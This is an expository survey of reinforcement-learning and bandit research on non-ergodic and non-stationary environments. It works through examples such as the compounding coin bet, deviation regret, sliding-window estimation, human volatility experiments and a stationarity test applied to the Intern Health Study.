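In *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber present a program that, as Demski describes it, tries every possible strategy for longer and longer periods and spends a growing share of its time on whichever has worked best. This assumes an ergodic environment, where the effects of earlier actions eventually wear off, so a long enough trial of each strategy is a fair test. If the effects never wear off, a bad strategy may ruin a good one's chances before the good one is tried. Demski accepts that the real world may be ergodic in theory, but thinks we would have to wait until the heat death of the universe for the averages to settle.

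*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) examines a different consequence of the same assumption. Reinforcement learning programs are usually designed to maximize expected reward, which is an average over many hypothetical runs. If the reward process is not ergodic, the reward from one long run can differ greatly from that average, and a strategy that is excellent on average can be disastrous for nearly everyone who follows it.

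The main example is a bet on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But over a long history, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is √0.9, or about 0.949, a round, so a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent a round.

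After two rounds, a gambler who started with 100 has 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The average is 110.25, but only one gambler in four is ahead. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150 but median wealth is about 0.52. Only about 14 per cent of gamblers have more than they started with, and a few enormous fortunes account for the average.

The coin is always fair and the payouts never change, so the bet is strongly stationary. Even so, the average over many gamblers is a very poor guide to what will happen to one of them. A gambler's own record is better evidence, but only if we use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n multipliers. The geometric mean will approach 0.949, while the ordinary average will approach 1.05 and make the bet look good.

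Baumann and colleagues let the gambler choose what fraction of wealth to stake each round. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, but wealth grows fastest in the long run with a stake of a quarter, at about 0.6 per cent a round. Any stake above a half leads to long-run losses. The researchers report that a widely used learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), lost money on this game, though it did less badly than a gambler who stakes everything. A branch of the field called average-reward learning optimises reward per step over an endless run. This doesn't solve the problem, because it still takes an expectation over possible runs and so still recommends staking everything.

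Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies. One is to transform the returns so that their increments become ergodic, which for this bet means working with the logarithm of wealth. A program can learn the transformation, but only from a recorded run. Another is to reward the program partly for its long-run growth rate, estimated from the geometric mean of recent results. This adds two settings for the designer to tune and so far works only where the program chooses from a limited list of actions. The third is to have the program make the same choice many times within each training episode, so that its training includes the compounding. All three help programs do better on the coin game, but researchers have tried them only in fairly simple environments.

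The success-story algorithm works from a single history, so it doesn't average over hypothetical gamblers. It can still fail on this bet if its reward is money won or lost. A typical gambler who stakes everything goes from 100 to about 7 in the first 50 rounds, an average loss of 1.86 a round, and then to 0.5 in the next 50, an average loss of 0.13. The algorithm would therefore accept a useless change made at round 50, because the losses shrink once the gambler has little left to lose. If the reward were the change in the logarithm of wealth, both stretches would have the same negative average reward.

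A process can be non-ergodic without compounding. Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one for each time step. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10, but on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody in the crowd destroys the robot. The expected reward for a single trip is about 89 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. Over many trips, a robot that keeps taking the direct route is almost certain to be destroyed, after which it earns nothing.

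A track record is a poor defence against this kind of risk. After 50 trips by the direct route, about 60 per cent of robots will still be working, and each will have a perfect record, averaging 90 points a trip. A completely safe route with the same rewards would produce the same record. An observer would need the records of the destroyed robots, or some knowledge of the crowd, to see the danger.

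### Choosing settings with the whole life in view

The programs in these examples have to learn with no preview of what is coming, but researchers who test learning programs often use one to choose an algorithm's settings, such as how strongly it reacts to each new result. On Atari video games, a common benchmark, designers test each setting for 200 million frames, choose the best, and then report its results over 200 million frames.

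Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this lifetime tuning and argue that it is the wrong way to evaluate continual reinforcement learning, in which a program is meant to go on learning indefinitely. If conditions change at frame 150 million, a designer who has tested every setting on all 200 million frames will choose one that copes with the change. The resulting record shows how well the algorithm does when its settings are chosen with knowledge of later conditions, which no one who deploys it in a changing world will have.

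To test how much this matters, Mesbahi and colleagues ran two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, in several environments that never restart or that change over time. With tuning over the agent's whole lifetime, all the algorithms they compared succeeded equally, so they could not tell from the results which were suited to continual learning. When they limited tuning to a fraction of the lifetime, algorithms designed for continual learning did better than the standard ones.

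The maze experiments of 1997 have this weakness too. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 learning rates, which control the size of each change, and compared the search programs at the rates that minimised their steps over the whole simulation. The figures of 1.82 million and 873,000 steps therefore both come from lifetime tuning. However, the program with the success-story algorithm solved every task in acceptable time at all 95 rates, while the program without it worked only at low rates when it carried its lessons from one set of goals to the next. For someone who has to choose a rate before seeing the tasks, working at a wide range of rates may matter more than the difference in steps.

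### Regret without a fixed best strategy

Doing well is harder to define when learning never ends. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for treating learning as the search for a solution, after which the program can stop. They would rather treat it as continual adaptation, but they leave open how to evaluate such learning and whether existing measures still apply. One such measure is regret, which is how much less an agent earned than some benchmark, such as the best single strategy in hindsight.

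Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a version of regret they call deviation regret. They reject average reward because, when an agent cannot return to earlier states, a high average may only mean that it happened to end up where rewards are high. Deviation regret is based on whether a systematic change to the agent's strategy would have earned more reward from the situations it actually reached.

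A deviation φ is a rule for modifying strategies, such as "always turn left at this junction" or "use this fixed strategy instead". For each time t, let D(t) be the reward the agent could expect over the next H steps if it applied the deviation from then on, and let A(t) be what it could expect if it carried on as it was. Rewards further in the future count for less. The deviation regret over a life of T steps is

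(1/T) × the sum of [D(t) − A(t)] for t = 1, …, T.

An agent does well by this measure if the figure approaches zero, or falls below it, for every deviation in a chosen set.

Demski's falling reward causes no trouble here. D(t) and A(t) cover the same hours, so the environment subtracts the same amount from both and the trend cancels out. After the success-story algorithm has undone the useful change, the deviation "use the changed strategy" would earn 15 points more in every hour, so the regret is positive and reveals the mistake. (The mathematical results assume that rewards are bounded, so they wouldn't cover a fall that goes on forever.)

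The agent never observes what the deviation would have earned, but it can estimate this if it acts with some randomness. It will sometimes do what the deviation would have done, and it can give those occasions extra weight. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as experience accumulates, provided the agent takes every action with some minimum probability. Convergence may take a very long time. For example, if the agent chooses the deviation's action one time in five, it will match the deviation for ten steps in a row only about once in ten million attempts.

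Deviation regret does not penalize an agent for past mistakes that it can no longer usefully reverse. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay in a good state and gain 2 points a step, stay in a worse one and gain 1, or switch between them and lose 10. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If the agent strays into the worse state, staying there is worth 2 in total, while switching back is worth −10 + 4/2 = −8. It should therefore stay, but a measure that compared it with an agent that had never left the good state would penalize it for doing so. Switching back is better for a more patient agent, for which each step counts more than 11/12 as much as the one before.

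This forgiveness is a serious drawback for someone choosing between agents. Anyone buying a delivery robot, for example, wants to know whether it will get itself destroyed. Once the robot has been destroyed, no deviation can earn it any reward, so each later step adds zero to its regret and its average regret drifts towards zero. Elelimy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. They recommend it for judging whether an agent is adapting well to its own circumstances.

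The researchers tried the measure on a simulated swimming robot, which they altered so that the task never restarted. They trained PPO on it for 50 million steps and repeated the experiment ten times. In every run, the program learned at first but had failed by 20 million steps. Average reward showed the failure, but not whether the program could have avoided it. So Elelimy and colleagues saved copies of the program from different points in its learning and used them as deviations. After the program had failed, the best of these copies would almost always have earned more from the same situations.

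The success-story algorithm goes back to earlier versions, so it might have helped here, though the experiment didn't test it. The researchers also had an easier choice than a working program would, because they picked the best copy after seeing how the run went, while the program would have had to pick one during the run.

A simpler response is to stop the learning once a version has passed its tests and deploy that version unchanged. This makes the track record more useful, because all the frozen program's results come from the same version that will be running tomorrow. Freezing also prevents the kind of collapse seen in the swimming robot and stops harmful changes from accumulating under a rising trend.

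But a frozen program still depends on its environment staying much as it was during the tests. Elelimy and colleagues doubt that the environment will stay that way where continual learning is most needed. They argue that even an unchanging world may be too complex for an agent to represent, and will then look to the agent like a world that keeps changing. If so, a frozen program will keep meeting conditions that its tests did not cover. Whether to freeze a program depends on whether the changes it would make to itself are likely to do more damage before somebody notices than the changes in the world that it fails to adapt to.

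## Choosing between options whose payoffs change

An agent that keeps learning has to decide how much its past experience still counts. Researchers often study this decision using the multi-armed bandit, a simple problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and plays one per round. The gambler sees only that machine's result, so trying a doubtful machine (exploration) means giving up a round on the one that looks best (exploitation).

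In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing each one's chances of paying out. Websites face the same problem when they choose which advertisement to show, as do firms that set prices without knowing the demand. In the classic version, each machine's chances stay fixed, so the gambler can use all of its past results to estimate them. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) traces the problem to a 1933 paper on drug testing and studies chances that change over time.

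### How far back to look

Suppose a machine pays out on 80 per cent of its first 900 tries and 20 per cent of the next 100. Its lifetime average is (720 + 20)/1,000, or 74 per cent, with a standard error of only 1.3 points, but this is 54 points too high as a forecast of the next try. The last 50 tries average about 20 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or nearly 6 points. This recent average is less precise than the lifetime average but a much more accurate forecast.

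Now the gambler can also play a second machine, which they know pays out half the time. A gambler who goes by lifetime averages will stay with the first machine until its average falls to 50 per cent, about 900 tries after the change, and will miss about 270 payouts by then. A gambler with an evaluation window of 50 tries will leave after about 25 tries and miss seven or eight payouts.

A window of five tries would react even faster. But while the first machine still pays out 80 per cent of the time, any five tries have a 6 per cent chance of including two payouts or fewer, so the gambler would soon leave the better machine by mistake. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. An estimate based on few observations has a large random error, but adding older ones may make it reflect a payout rate that has since changed.

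If the payout rate drifts steadily, we can calculate the best compromise. Let the rate change by d per try, and let each result have noise variance s². The average of the last w results describes the rate as it was about w/2 tries ago, so it is off by dw/2. Its random error has variance s²/w. The expected squared error is therefore about

d²w²/4 + s²/w.

This is smallest where d²w/2 = s²/w², which gives

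w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3).

A machine that pays out 80 or 20 per cent of the time has noise of s² = 0.16. If its payout rate drifts by d = 0.001, the best window is about 68 tries. The drift then puts the estimate off by 3.4 points and noise by a typical 4.8 points, and the typical combined error is 5.9 points.

The gambler doesn't need to get the window exactly right. The error is 7.1 points with half the best window and 7.6 with twice the best window. The gambler doesn't need to know the drift precisely either, because the best window changes proportionally less than the drift does. If the drift slows to an eighth of its former speed, the best window becomes only four times as long.

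Drift does limit how small the error can get, though. If the rate is constant, the lifetime average gets closer and closer to it as results accumulate. With a drift of 0.001, no window brings the error below 5.9 points, however long the record is.

A gambler who is sure the drift is steady can do better by fitting a straight line to the results and extending it. The line needs about 180 tries to beat the best window, because the gambler has to estimate a slope as well as a level. With 400 tries, its error is only about 4 points. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) presents a learning program based on this idea. The program estimates how a strategy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to those estimates and chooses the strategy with the best forecast.

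When we forecast by fitting a straight line to past results and extending it one step, the oldest third of the results have negative weight, so a higher payout long ago lowers the forecast. Chandak and colleagues found the same effect in their program, which sometimes did better by choosing strategies that would have done badly in early episodes.

The method assumes that performance changes smoothly and for outside reasons. A sudden change violates the assumption of smoothness. A straight line fitted to all 1,000 results from the first machine forecasts a payout rate of about 58 per cent for the next try, but the true rate is 20 per cent.

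### Windows, discounts and alarms

A sliding window counts recent results in full and ignores the rest. Discounting reduces the weight of old results gradually instead. Each time a new result arrives, the weight of every earlier one shrinks by the same small percentage. A program can do this without storing the record, by applying the rule

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate),

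where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Under steady drift the estimate trails the true rate by d/α, and its random error has a variance of about s²α/2. The best learning rate is then (4d²/s²)^(1/3), which is 2 divided by the best window. In the example it is 0.029, and the error is again 5.9 points. A result from 68 tries ago still has about 13 per cent of the weight of the latest one.

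*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) treats the window as a special case of discounting, in which results older than a cutoff lose all their weight at once. It also reports that in experiments with changing payoffs, windows did slightly better than gradual discounting, and both did far better than a standard program that made no allowance for change.

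A third approach is to keep everything until there are signs of a change. Suppose the gambler checks each block of ten tries and treats three payouts or fewer as an alarm. A machine that pays out 80 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm at some point in 900 tries. If its rate then drops to 20 per cent, the next block has an 88 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. So the gambler can use up to 900 results before the break and discard them soon after it. Slow drift can escape this method, because a machine that has slipped from 80 to 70 per cent sets off the alarm in only about 1 per cent of blocks. (Formal tests of stationarity refine the same idea.)

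In a bandit problem, forgetting old results also affects which machines the gambler tries. Many programs score each machine by its average so far plus a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for machines with fewer tries, and play the machine with the highest score. If the program counts only recent tries, the results of a machine it hasn't played lately drop out, so that machine's margin grows and the program eventually tries it again.

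Such checks are wasteful when payoffs are stable but necessary when they change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008), by Garivier and Moulines, quantifies this conflict. It measures regret against an oracle that always plays whichever machine is currently best, whereas the usual comparison with rival advisers is the best single adviser in hindsight. When payoffs are stable, the most efficient programs have regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Garivier and Moulines prove that if payoffs can change suddenly, the regret of any such program must grow at least as fast as T/log T, which is nearly in proportion to T.

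An efficient program rarely returns to a machine it has rejected. In 10,000 rounds it may do so about ten times, up to a constant factor, so if the rejected machine becomes the best, the program may not detect the change for about 1,000 rounds.

### How much change a learner can follow

Besbes and colleagues limit how much payout rates can change over the whole game. They take the largest change in any machine's rate in each round, add these up, and require the total to stay within a budget V. The machine whose rate fell suddenly from 80 to 20 per cent adds 0.6 to the total, as does a machine that drifts by 0.001 a try for 600 tries.

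With K machines and T rounds, they show that the lowest regret a gambler can guarantee is of the order of

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

apart from a factor that depends only on the number of machines. In a stable world, it is of the order of √T at most. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is the difference between losing 10,000 payouts and losing 1,000, even if V is only 1 and K is small.

In the proof, an opponent divides the game into blocks of Δ rounds. In each block, one randomly chosen machine pays out with probability ½ + ε, slightly more than half the time, and the others pay out exactly half the time. The gambler needs about 1/ε² rounds to find the better machine. If the opponent sets ε at about 1/√Δ, the block ends before the gambler can be confident which machine is better. The gambler then loses about ε a round, which comes to about √Δ per block and T/√Δ over all T rounds.

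The opponent prefers short blocks because the gambler loses more with them. But each new block uses up ε of the budget, and there are T/Δ blocks, so the shortest blocks the budget allows are about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds long. The gambler then loses about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For example, over 1,000 rounds, a budget of 1 allows blocks of 100 rounds and an advantage of 10 points, and the gambler's loss is of the order of 100 payouts. A budget of 8 allows blocks of 25 rounds and an advantage of 20 points, which doubles the loss.

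The average change per round is V/T, and the block length is proportional to (V/T)^(−2/3). The best window under steady drift depends on d in the same way. Besbes and colleagues come close to the theoretical limit with a program that discards everything it has learned at the end of each block and restarts. For two machines and 5,000 rounds, their formula gives blocks of about 330 rounds with a budget of 1 and about 70 rounds with a budget of 10. In simulations with a fixed budget, the program's regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

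*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that sliding windows and discounting can also match this rate of growth. The choice between the methods therefore depends less on these guarantees than on whether change is likely to be sudden or gradual.

This gives one way to mark where weak stationarity ends. Regret per round is on the order of (KV/T)^(1/3). If total change, V, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the gambler eventually earns almost as much per round as the oracle. If V grows in proportion to T, the gambler can't be sure of ever catching up.

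As a border between the two grades, this is too strict in one respect. A payout rate that wanders up and down by 0.001 a try forever uses a budget that grows in proportion to time. But a window of 68 tries will usually estimate that rate to within several points, so the record is far from useless. The rate has to move much faster before the record loses its value. At about 11 points a try, the window formula gives a best window of three tries and an error of 28 points. Someone who ignored the record and always guessed 50 per cent would do about as well, if all rates were equally likely. (This is only a rough guide, because a rate can't move in one direction at that speed for more than nine tries.)

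The budget also does not depend on whether the change has a pattern. A machine that alternates between 80 and 20 per cent uses 0.6 of the budget on every try. But once the gambler notices the alternation, the machine is as easy to predict as two stable ones. Under the working definitions, stationarity is absent only if change is both fast and irregular.

The gambler also has to know the budget to set the best window or restart interval. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) tests a program that treats the choice of window as another bandit problem, trying different lengths and favouring those that have earned more. In simulations where the budget grew as the cube root of T, this program had much lower regret than one with a window set in advance. But it chooses windows by their track records, which are useful only if the pace of change is fairly stable.

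### The hidden-state objection

The farmer's world never changed if its description includes the position of the weather station. Someone could likewise object that the first machine never changed, because it may contain a hidden switch that moves according to a fixed rule. If we can redescribe any changing machine this way, the difference between stationary and non-stationary problems may seem to be only a matter of description.

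A bandit is usually defined as non-stationary if its payoff distributions change over time. In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) show that this definition can classify the same bandit as stationary or non-stationary depending on how we describe it. Suppose a machine secretly flips a fair coin before each round and pays out only if the coin lands heads. If we include the coin in the description, the machine is non-stationary because its chance of paying out varies between 0 and 100 per cent from round to round. If we leave the coin out, the chance is always 50 per cent, so the machine is stationary. No gambler could tell the two descriptions apart by playing.

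Liu and colleagues propose a definition that refers only to results. A bandit is stationary if playing any sequence of machines, a₁, …, aₙ, in any list of distinct rounds, t₁, …, tₙ, gives results with the same joint distribution as playing it in any other list of distinct rounds, t′₁, …, t′ₙ. In other words, the probabilities may depend on which machines the gambler plays but not on when. The machine with the coin is stationary by this definition, however we describe it.

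Now suppose the coin is sticky. In each round the machine has a 10 per cent chance of flipping it again, and otherwise leaves it as it was. Results from consecutive rounds then agree 95 per cent of the time, while results 100 rounds apart agree only about half the time. Because timing matters, this machine is non-stationary, and the gambler has to treat recent results differently from old ones, even though the objector is right that a fixed process produces them all.

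A statistician would call the sticky coin's results strictly stationary, because moving every date by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023), by Min and Russo, warns readers that bandit research and probability theory use the term differently. Bandit researchers call a problem non-stationary if its hidden state may change between rounds, while in probability theory a process is non-stationary if we can predict differences between dates in advance, such as lower payoffs at night.

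An earlier paper, *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022), called a bandit stationary if its rewards are exchangeable, which means that reordering the rounds doesn't change their joint distribution. This is close to the newer definition, but exchangeability also depends on results the gambler never sees. Suppose two machines pay out independently in odd rounds and always give the same result in even rounds. Their joint results are not exchangeable, but a gambler who plays one machine per round cannot detect the pattern, so Liu and colleagues classify the pair as stationary under the newer definition. They prove that a bandit is stationary under this definition exactly when it gives the gambler the same experience as some bandit with exchangeable rewards.

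Exchangeability also justifies using a lifetime average. If the order of a machine's results carries no information, the gambler can ignore the dates and keep only the number of tries and payouts; otherwise, ignoring the dates makes the forecast worse. Whether the order carries information separates strong from weak stationarity more precisely than the working definitions do, and this criterion doesn't depend on anything hidden inside the machine.

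But the definition doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones. A machine is non-stationary whether its payout rate falls by a tenth of a point in a year or it breaks down overnight. Both the definition and the change budget also assume that payoffs don't depend on what the gambler has played before, so neither applies to a robot that wears out its motors by running.

The hidden coin also makes regret harder to interpret. Suppose the gambler can play either the sticky coin machine or one that always pays out 80 per cent of the time. An oracle that sees the coin earns 0.9 payouts a round by playing the coin machine after heads and the other machine after tails. As the coin becomes less sticky, previous results reveal less about it, and the most a gambler who can't see it can earn approaches 0.8 a round. Even a perfect gambler then has a regret of nearly 0.1 a round. So regret that grows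 in proportion to time may only mean that the oracle has information that no gambler could have learned.

Liu and colleagues find that some programs for changing bandits make a related mistake. These programs estimate each machine's current hidden rate, draw a plausible value from each estimate and play the machine with the highest draw. If the coin is hardly sticky, they play the coin machine nearly half the time, because there is always a good chance that it is about to pay out. But they can't predict when it will, so they give up a machine that pays out 80 per cent of the time for one that pays out half the time.

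### Do people learn faster when the odds are unstable?

How quickly a gambler should stop relying on old results depends on how often the machines' payout rates change. Suppose a machine has been paying out on 80 per cent of tries and then pays out on only four of the next ten. That result is 16 times as likely if the rate has just dropped to 20 per cent as if it has stayed at 80. If such a drop comes before one in every hundred blocks of ten tries, the chance that the rate has dropped is about 14 per cent. If it comes before one block in four, the chance is about 84 per cent.

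*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people allow for this. Eighteen people aged 18 to 32 chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct in each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue had a 75 per cent chance of being correct. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the more likely colour switched every 30 or 40 trials and had an 80 per cent chance of being correct. Half of the participants began with the stable phase and the rest with the volatile one. Each rectangle also showed how many points it would earn if correct, so it was sometimes worth choosing the less likely colour.

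The researchers estimated each person's learning rate in the later part of each phase, using the same updating rule as in discounting. A learning rate of 0.1 roughly equals a window of 20 trials, and a rate of 0.2 a window of 10. People had higher rates in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005). The article shows the average rates only on a graph, so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction.

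Behrens and colleagues compared these choices with a Bayesian program that estimates the current chance of blue, how fast that chance is changing, and how much the speed of change itself varies. After the 120 stable trials, the program assigned a high probability to the chance of blue being 75 per cent and staying there. Fifteen trials after the chance dropped to 20 per cent, its estimates still did not clearly favour either a real change or a run of bad luck. After another 25 trials, its estimate had settled at the new rate, but it now assigned a higher probability to further changes and would adjust faster to the next one.

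People's average learning rates were close to the Bayesian program's in both phases. On difficult trials, where the expected points for the two colours were within five of each other, the program predicted 76 per cent of people's choices. A model with one fixed learning rate per person predicted 69 per cent, and a model with a separate rate for each phase predicted 73 per cent, according to the supplement by Behrens and colleagues. The program had no learning rates fitted to the participants. These results are good evidence that people adjust to unstable odds, but the program's small lead over the two-rate model is weaker evidence that they use its method.

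In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version in a brain scanner. When they saw the outcome of a trial, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in monitoring the results of actions, rose with the program's estimate of volatility. The difference in learning rates was only a trend in this experiment, which had fewer than half as many trials.

A later study, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, also found that people's learning rates adapted to volatility. Participants still chose worse when the odds were unstable, picking the option with the higher expected value in 73 per cent of volatile trials and 82 per cent of stable ones.

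### Noise that looks like change

These experiments varied how often the odds changed but not how noisy the outcomes were. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, argue that this leaves out half of the learner's problem. Random noise and real change both make outcomes more surprising, but the learner should give the latest result more weight after a real change and give each result less weight when outcomes are noisier.

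In their model, the true value of an option takes a random step in each trial, with variance v, and the learner sees that value with added noise of variance s². If the learner knows both variances, the best learning rate is

α = (u + v)/(u + v + s²),

where u is the variance of the learner's uncertainty after the previous trial. If v and s² stay constant, α settles at the value for which s²α² = v(1 − α). For the variances that Piray and Daw use in their simulations, this gives:

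| | Low noise (s² = 1) | High noise (s² = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change (v = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Fast change (v = 1.5) | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Tripling both variances makes outcomes much more erratic but leaves the best learning rate where it was.

A learner who looks only at how much outcomes vary from one trial to the next therefore can't tell which learning rate is best. The variance of the difference between successive outcomes is v + 2s². It is 4.5 both when v = 0.5 and s² = 2 and when v = 2.5 and s² = 1, but the best learning rates are about 0.39 and 0.77 respectively. The two cases differ in what follows a jump, because a jump caused by noise tends to reverse on the next trial, while a real change in value persists. Piray and Daw describe this using autocorrelation, the correlation between each outcome and the one before, which noise lowers and real change raises. The learner again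 needs to know the order of the results, and it takes many results to estimate a correlation well.

Experiments like the one by Behrens and colleagues couldn't have varied noise separately, because each outcome was either right or wrong, and the noise in such outcomes depends only on the odds. Other researchers had asked people to predict numbers under different amounts of noise and found, as the model predicts, that learning rates fell when noise rose.

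Older experiments on animals also fit the model. In one, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. If the tone came without the shock on a few trials at the end of training, the rats learned faster when the shock later became stronger. But animals that have been rewarded on only half of the trials take longer to learn that the rewards have stopped than animals rewarded on every trial. Both groups had experienced surprises, but in Piray and Daw's simulations, a sudden surprise after a stable period is evidence of change and raises the learning rate, while steady unpredictability is evidence of noise and lowers it.

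In the simulations, a learner that treats noise as small and constant attributes every surprise to change, so its learning rate rises with noise instead of falling. Piray and Daw suggest that this could explain why anxious people adjust less to volatile odds and often change their choice after a loss. A study of 122 people found more switching after losses among the anxious, but an earlier, smaller study found no significant overall effect of anxiety on learning rates. A simulated learner that instead treats change as small and constant attributes surprises to noise and learns more slowly when the world becomes less stable.

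*Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* reports something like that second pattern. The bats' learning rate averaged 0.22 in a stable environment and 0.14 in a volatile one, the opposite of what Behrens and colleagues found in people, though the rates varied widely. The bats may have been mistaking change for noise, but the experiment didn't vary the two separately, so it can't confirm this.

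Piray and Daw had called for experiments that vary both volatility and noise. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, published in September 2025, did so with people. Volatility affected learning rates overall (F(1, 29) = 9.48, p = 0.005). More noise lowered learning rates when the odds were volatile, as the model predicts, but made no difference when the odds were stable. At the end of each block, participants rated how volatile and how noisy it had been. Their ratings didn't differ between the conditions, even though they had adjusted how far back they looked.

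## Testing whether a treatment record still applies: mobile health

People may adjust how far back they look without noticing, but the designer of a health app has to choose deliberately. Many of these apps send prompts, such as a suggestion to go for a walk, and use past responses to work out when a prompt is worth sending. But users get used to prompts or grow tired of them. A message that once got people moving may later do nothing, or annoy them so much that they delete the app. The designer therefore needs to know which past responses still apply.

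In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues present a test for stationarity and apply it to the 2018 Intern Health Study, a 26-week trial with doctors in their first year of training in the United States. Each week, every intern had a one in four chance of being sent messages encouraging physical activity. Fitbit wristbands recorded steps and sleep, and the interns rated their mood every day.

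### What the test compares

Some changes in a record don't matter for this purpose. If the trial had sent more messages in its later weeks, the average step count might have risen even though interns responded to each message exactly as before. Li and colleagues therefore test for changes in the optimal Q-function, Q_t(a, s), which is the total reward a decision-maker can expect after taking action a in state s at time t and making the best possible choices from then on. In the trial, the action is to send messages or not, the state is the intern's recent steps, sleep and mood, and the reward is the average daily step count for the week. Each week's reward counts for 90 or 95 per cent as much as the previous week's.

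The null hypothesis is that Q_t(a, s) is the same at every time t, for every action and every state. If this is true, the best policy for sending messages doesn't change over time, but the policy can also stay the same when the hypothesis is false. Suppose cold weather lowers everyone's daily step count by 1,000, with or without messages. The Q-values fall, but the best times to send messages don't change. The test might then lead a designer to throw away data that would still be useful.

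For a stretch of the record from time T₀ to time T, the test works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate date u that is not too close to either end.
2. Estimate the Q-function from the data before u, and again from the data after u.
3. Average the absolute difference between the two estimates over all the states and actions in the record, and multiply it by √[(u − T₀)(T − u)]/(T − T₀).
4. Do this for every candidate date and keep the largest result.

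The multiplier is 0.5 for a date in the middle of the stretch and 0.3 for a date a tenth of the way in. Dates near the ends get a smaller multiplier because one of the two estimates then relies on very little data.

The estimates in step 2 come from a series of regressions. The program starts with every Q-value at zero. For each week, it adds the reward to the discounted value of the following week's best action, using its current estimates. It then fits a new Q-function that predicts these sums from states and actions, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

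Chance will make the two estimates differ even if nothing has changed. To find out by how much, Li and colleagues multiply the prediction errors in the data by random numbers and recalculate the result many times. They reject the null hypothesis of no change if fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated results are larger than the real one. They also tried two versions of the test that use the largest difference in any state instead of the average. In most simulated settings, any two of the three versions agreed more than 95 per cent of the time.

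To decide how much of the record to use, they test a short recent stretch, then progressively longer ones reaching further back, until the test first rejects. They keep the longest stretch tested before that rejection, or the whole record if the test never rejects. The length of the evaluation window therefore depends on the data and not on an assumed rate of drift.

### How well it works in simulations

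Li and colleagues simulated 25 or 100 people over 100 time points, with a change at time 50. When a stretch contained no change, the test raised false alarms at about the intended rate, but they ran each simulation only 100 times, so an observed rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about two percentage points. The test detected the change more often with more people and when the stretch reached further back before time 50. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones. The estimated time of the change was usually close to 50, but varied more in some settings with 25 people.

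They also simulated 200 people between times 100 and 300, with a new change every 50 time points on average. A program that repeated the backward search after every 15 time points earned much more than one that learned from all the data. In most cases, it also did at least as well as programs that gradually gave old data less weight. The results of those programs depended on how quickly they reduced the weight. But each simulated change reversed the effect of the treatment, so old data favored the wrong action. In practice, a treatment may only become weaker, and old data would then do less harm.

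An earlier version of the paper by Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) includes a simulation designed to resemble the intern trial, with 100 people, 50 time points and a change at time 25. The test raised too many false alarms when the stretch began at the change, because people's first few states afterwards still reflected the old conditions. The problem disappeared when the stretch began five time points later. The search usually placed the change at about time 30, so it discarded a few usable time points.

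### The interns' steps

For the real trial, Li and colleagues used the first 22 weeks to search for changes and learn a policy for sending messages. They then used the last four weeks to estimate how well the policy would perform. They analysed three medical specialties separately because their work schedules differ, and compared each policy with one learned from all 22 weeks.

| Specialty | Interns | Data kept | Estimated difference from using all 22 weeks |
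|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | last 6 weeks | 129 to 168 more steps a day |
| Paediatrics | 211 | last 5 weeks | 42 to 112 fewer steps a day |
| Family practice | 125 | all 22 weeks | none |

The ranges come from the two discount rates. In emergency medicine, the gain is about 2 per cent of a daily total of roughly 8,100 steps. The policy learned from all 22 weeks was an estimated 284 to 350 steps better than the trial's random messages, so about two thirds of the total improvement came from learning a policy and a third from discarding old data. The date of the cut-off seems to matter, because a randomly chosen date did about as well as using all the data at one discount rate and slightly worse at the other.

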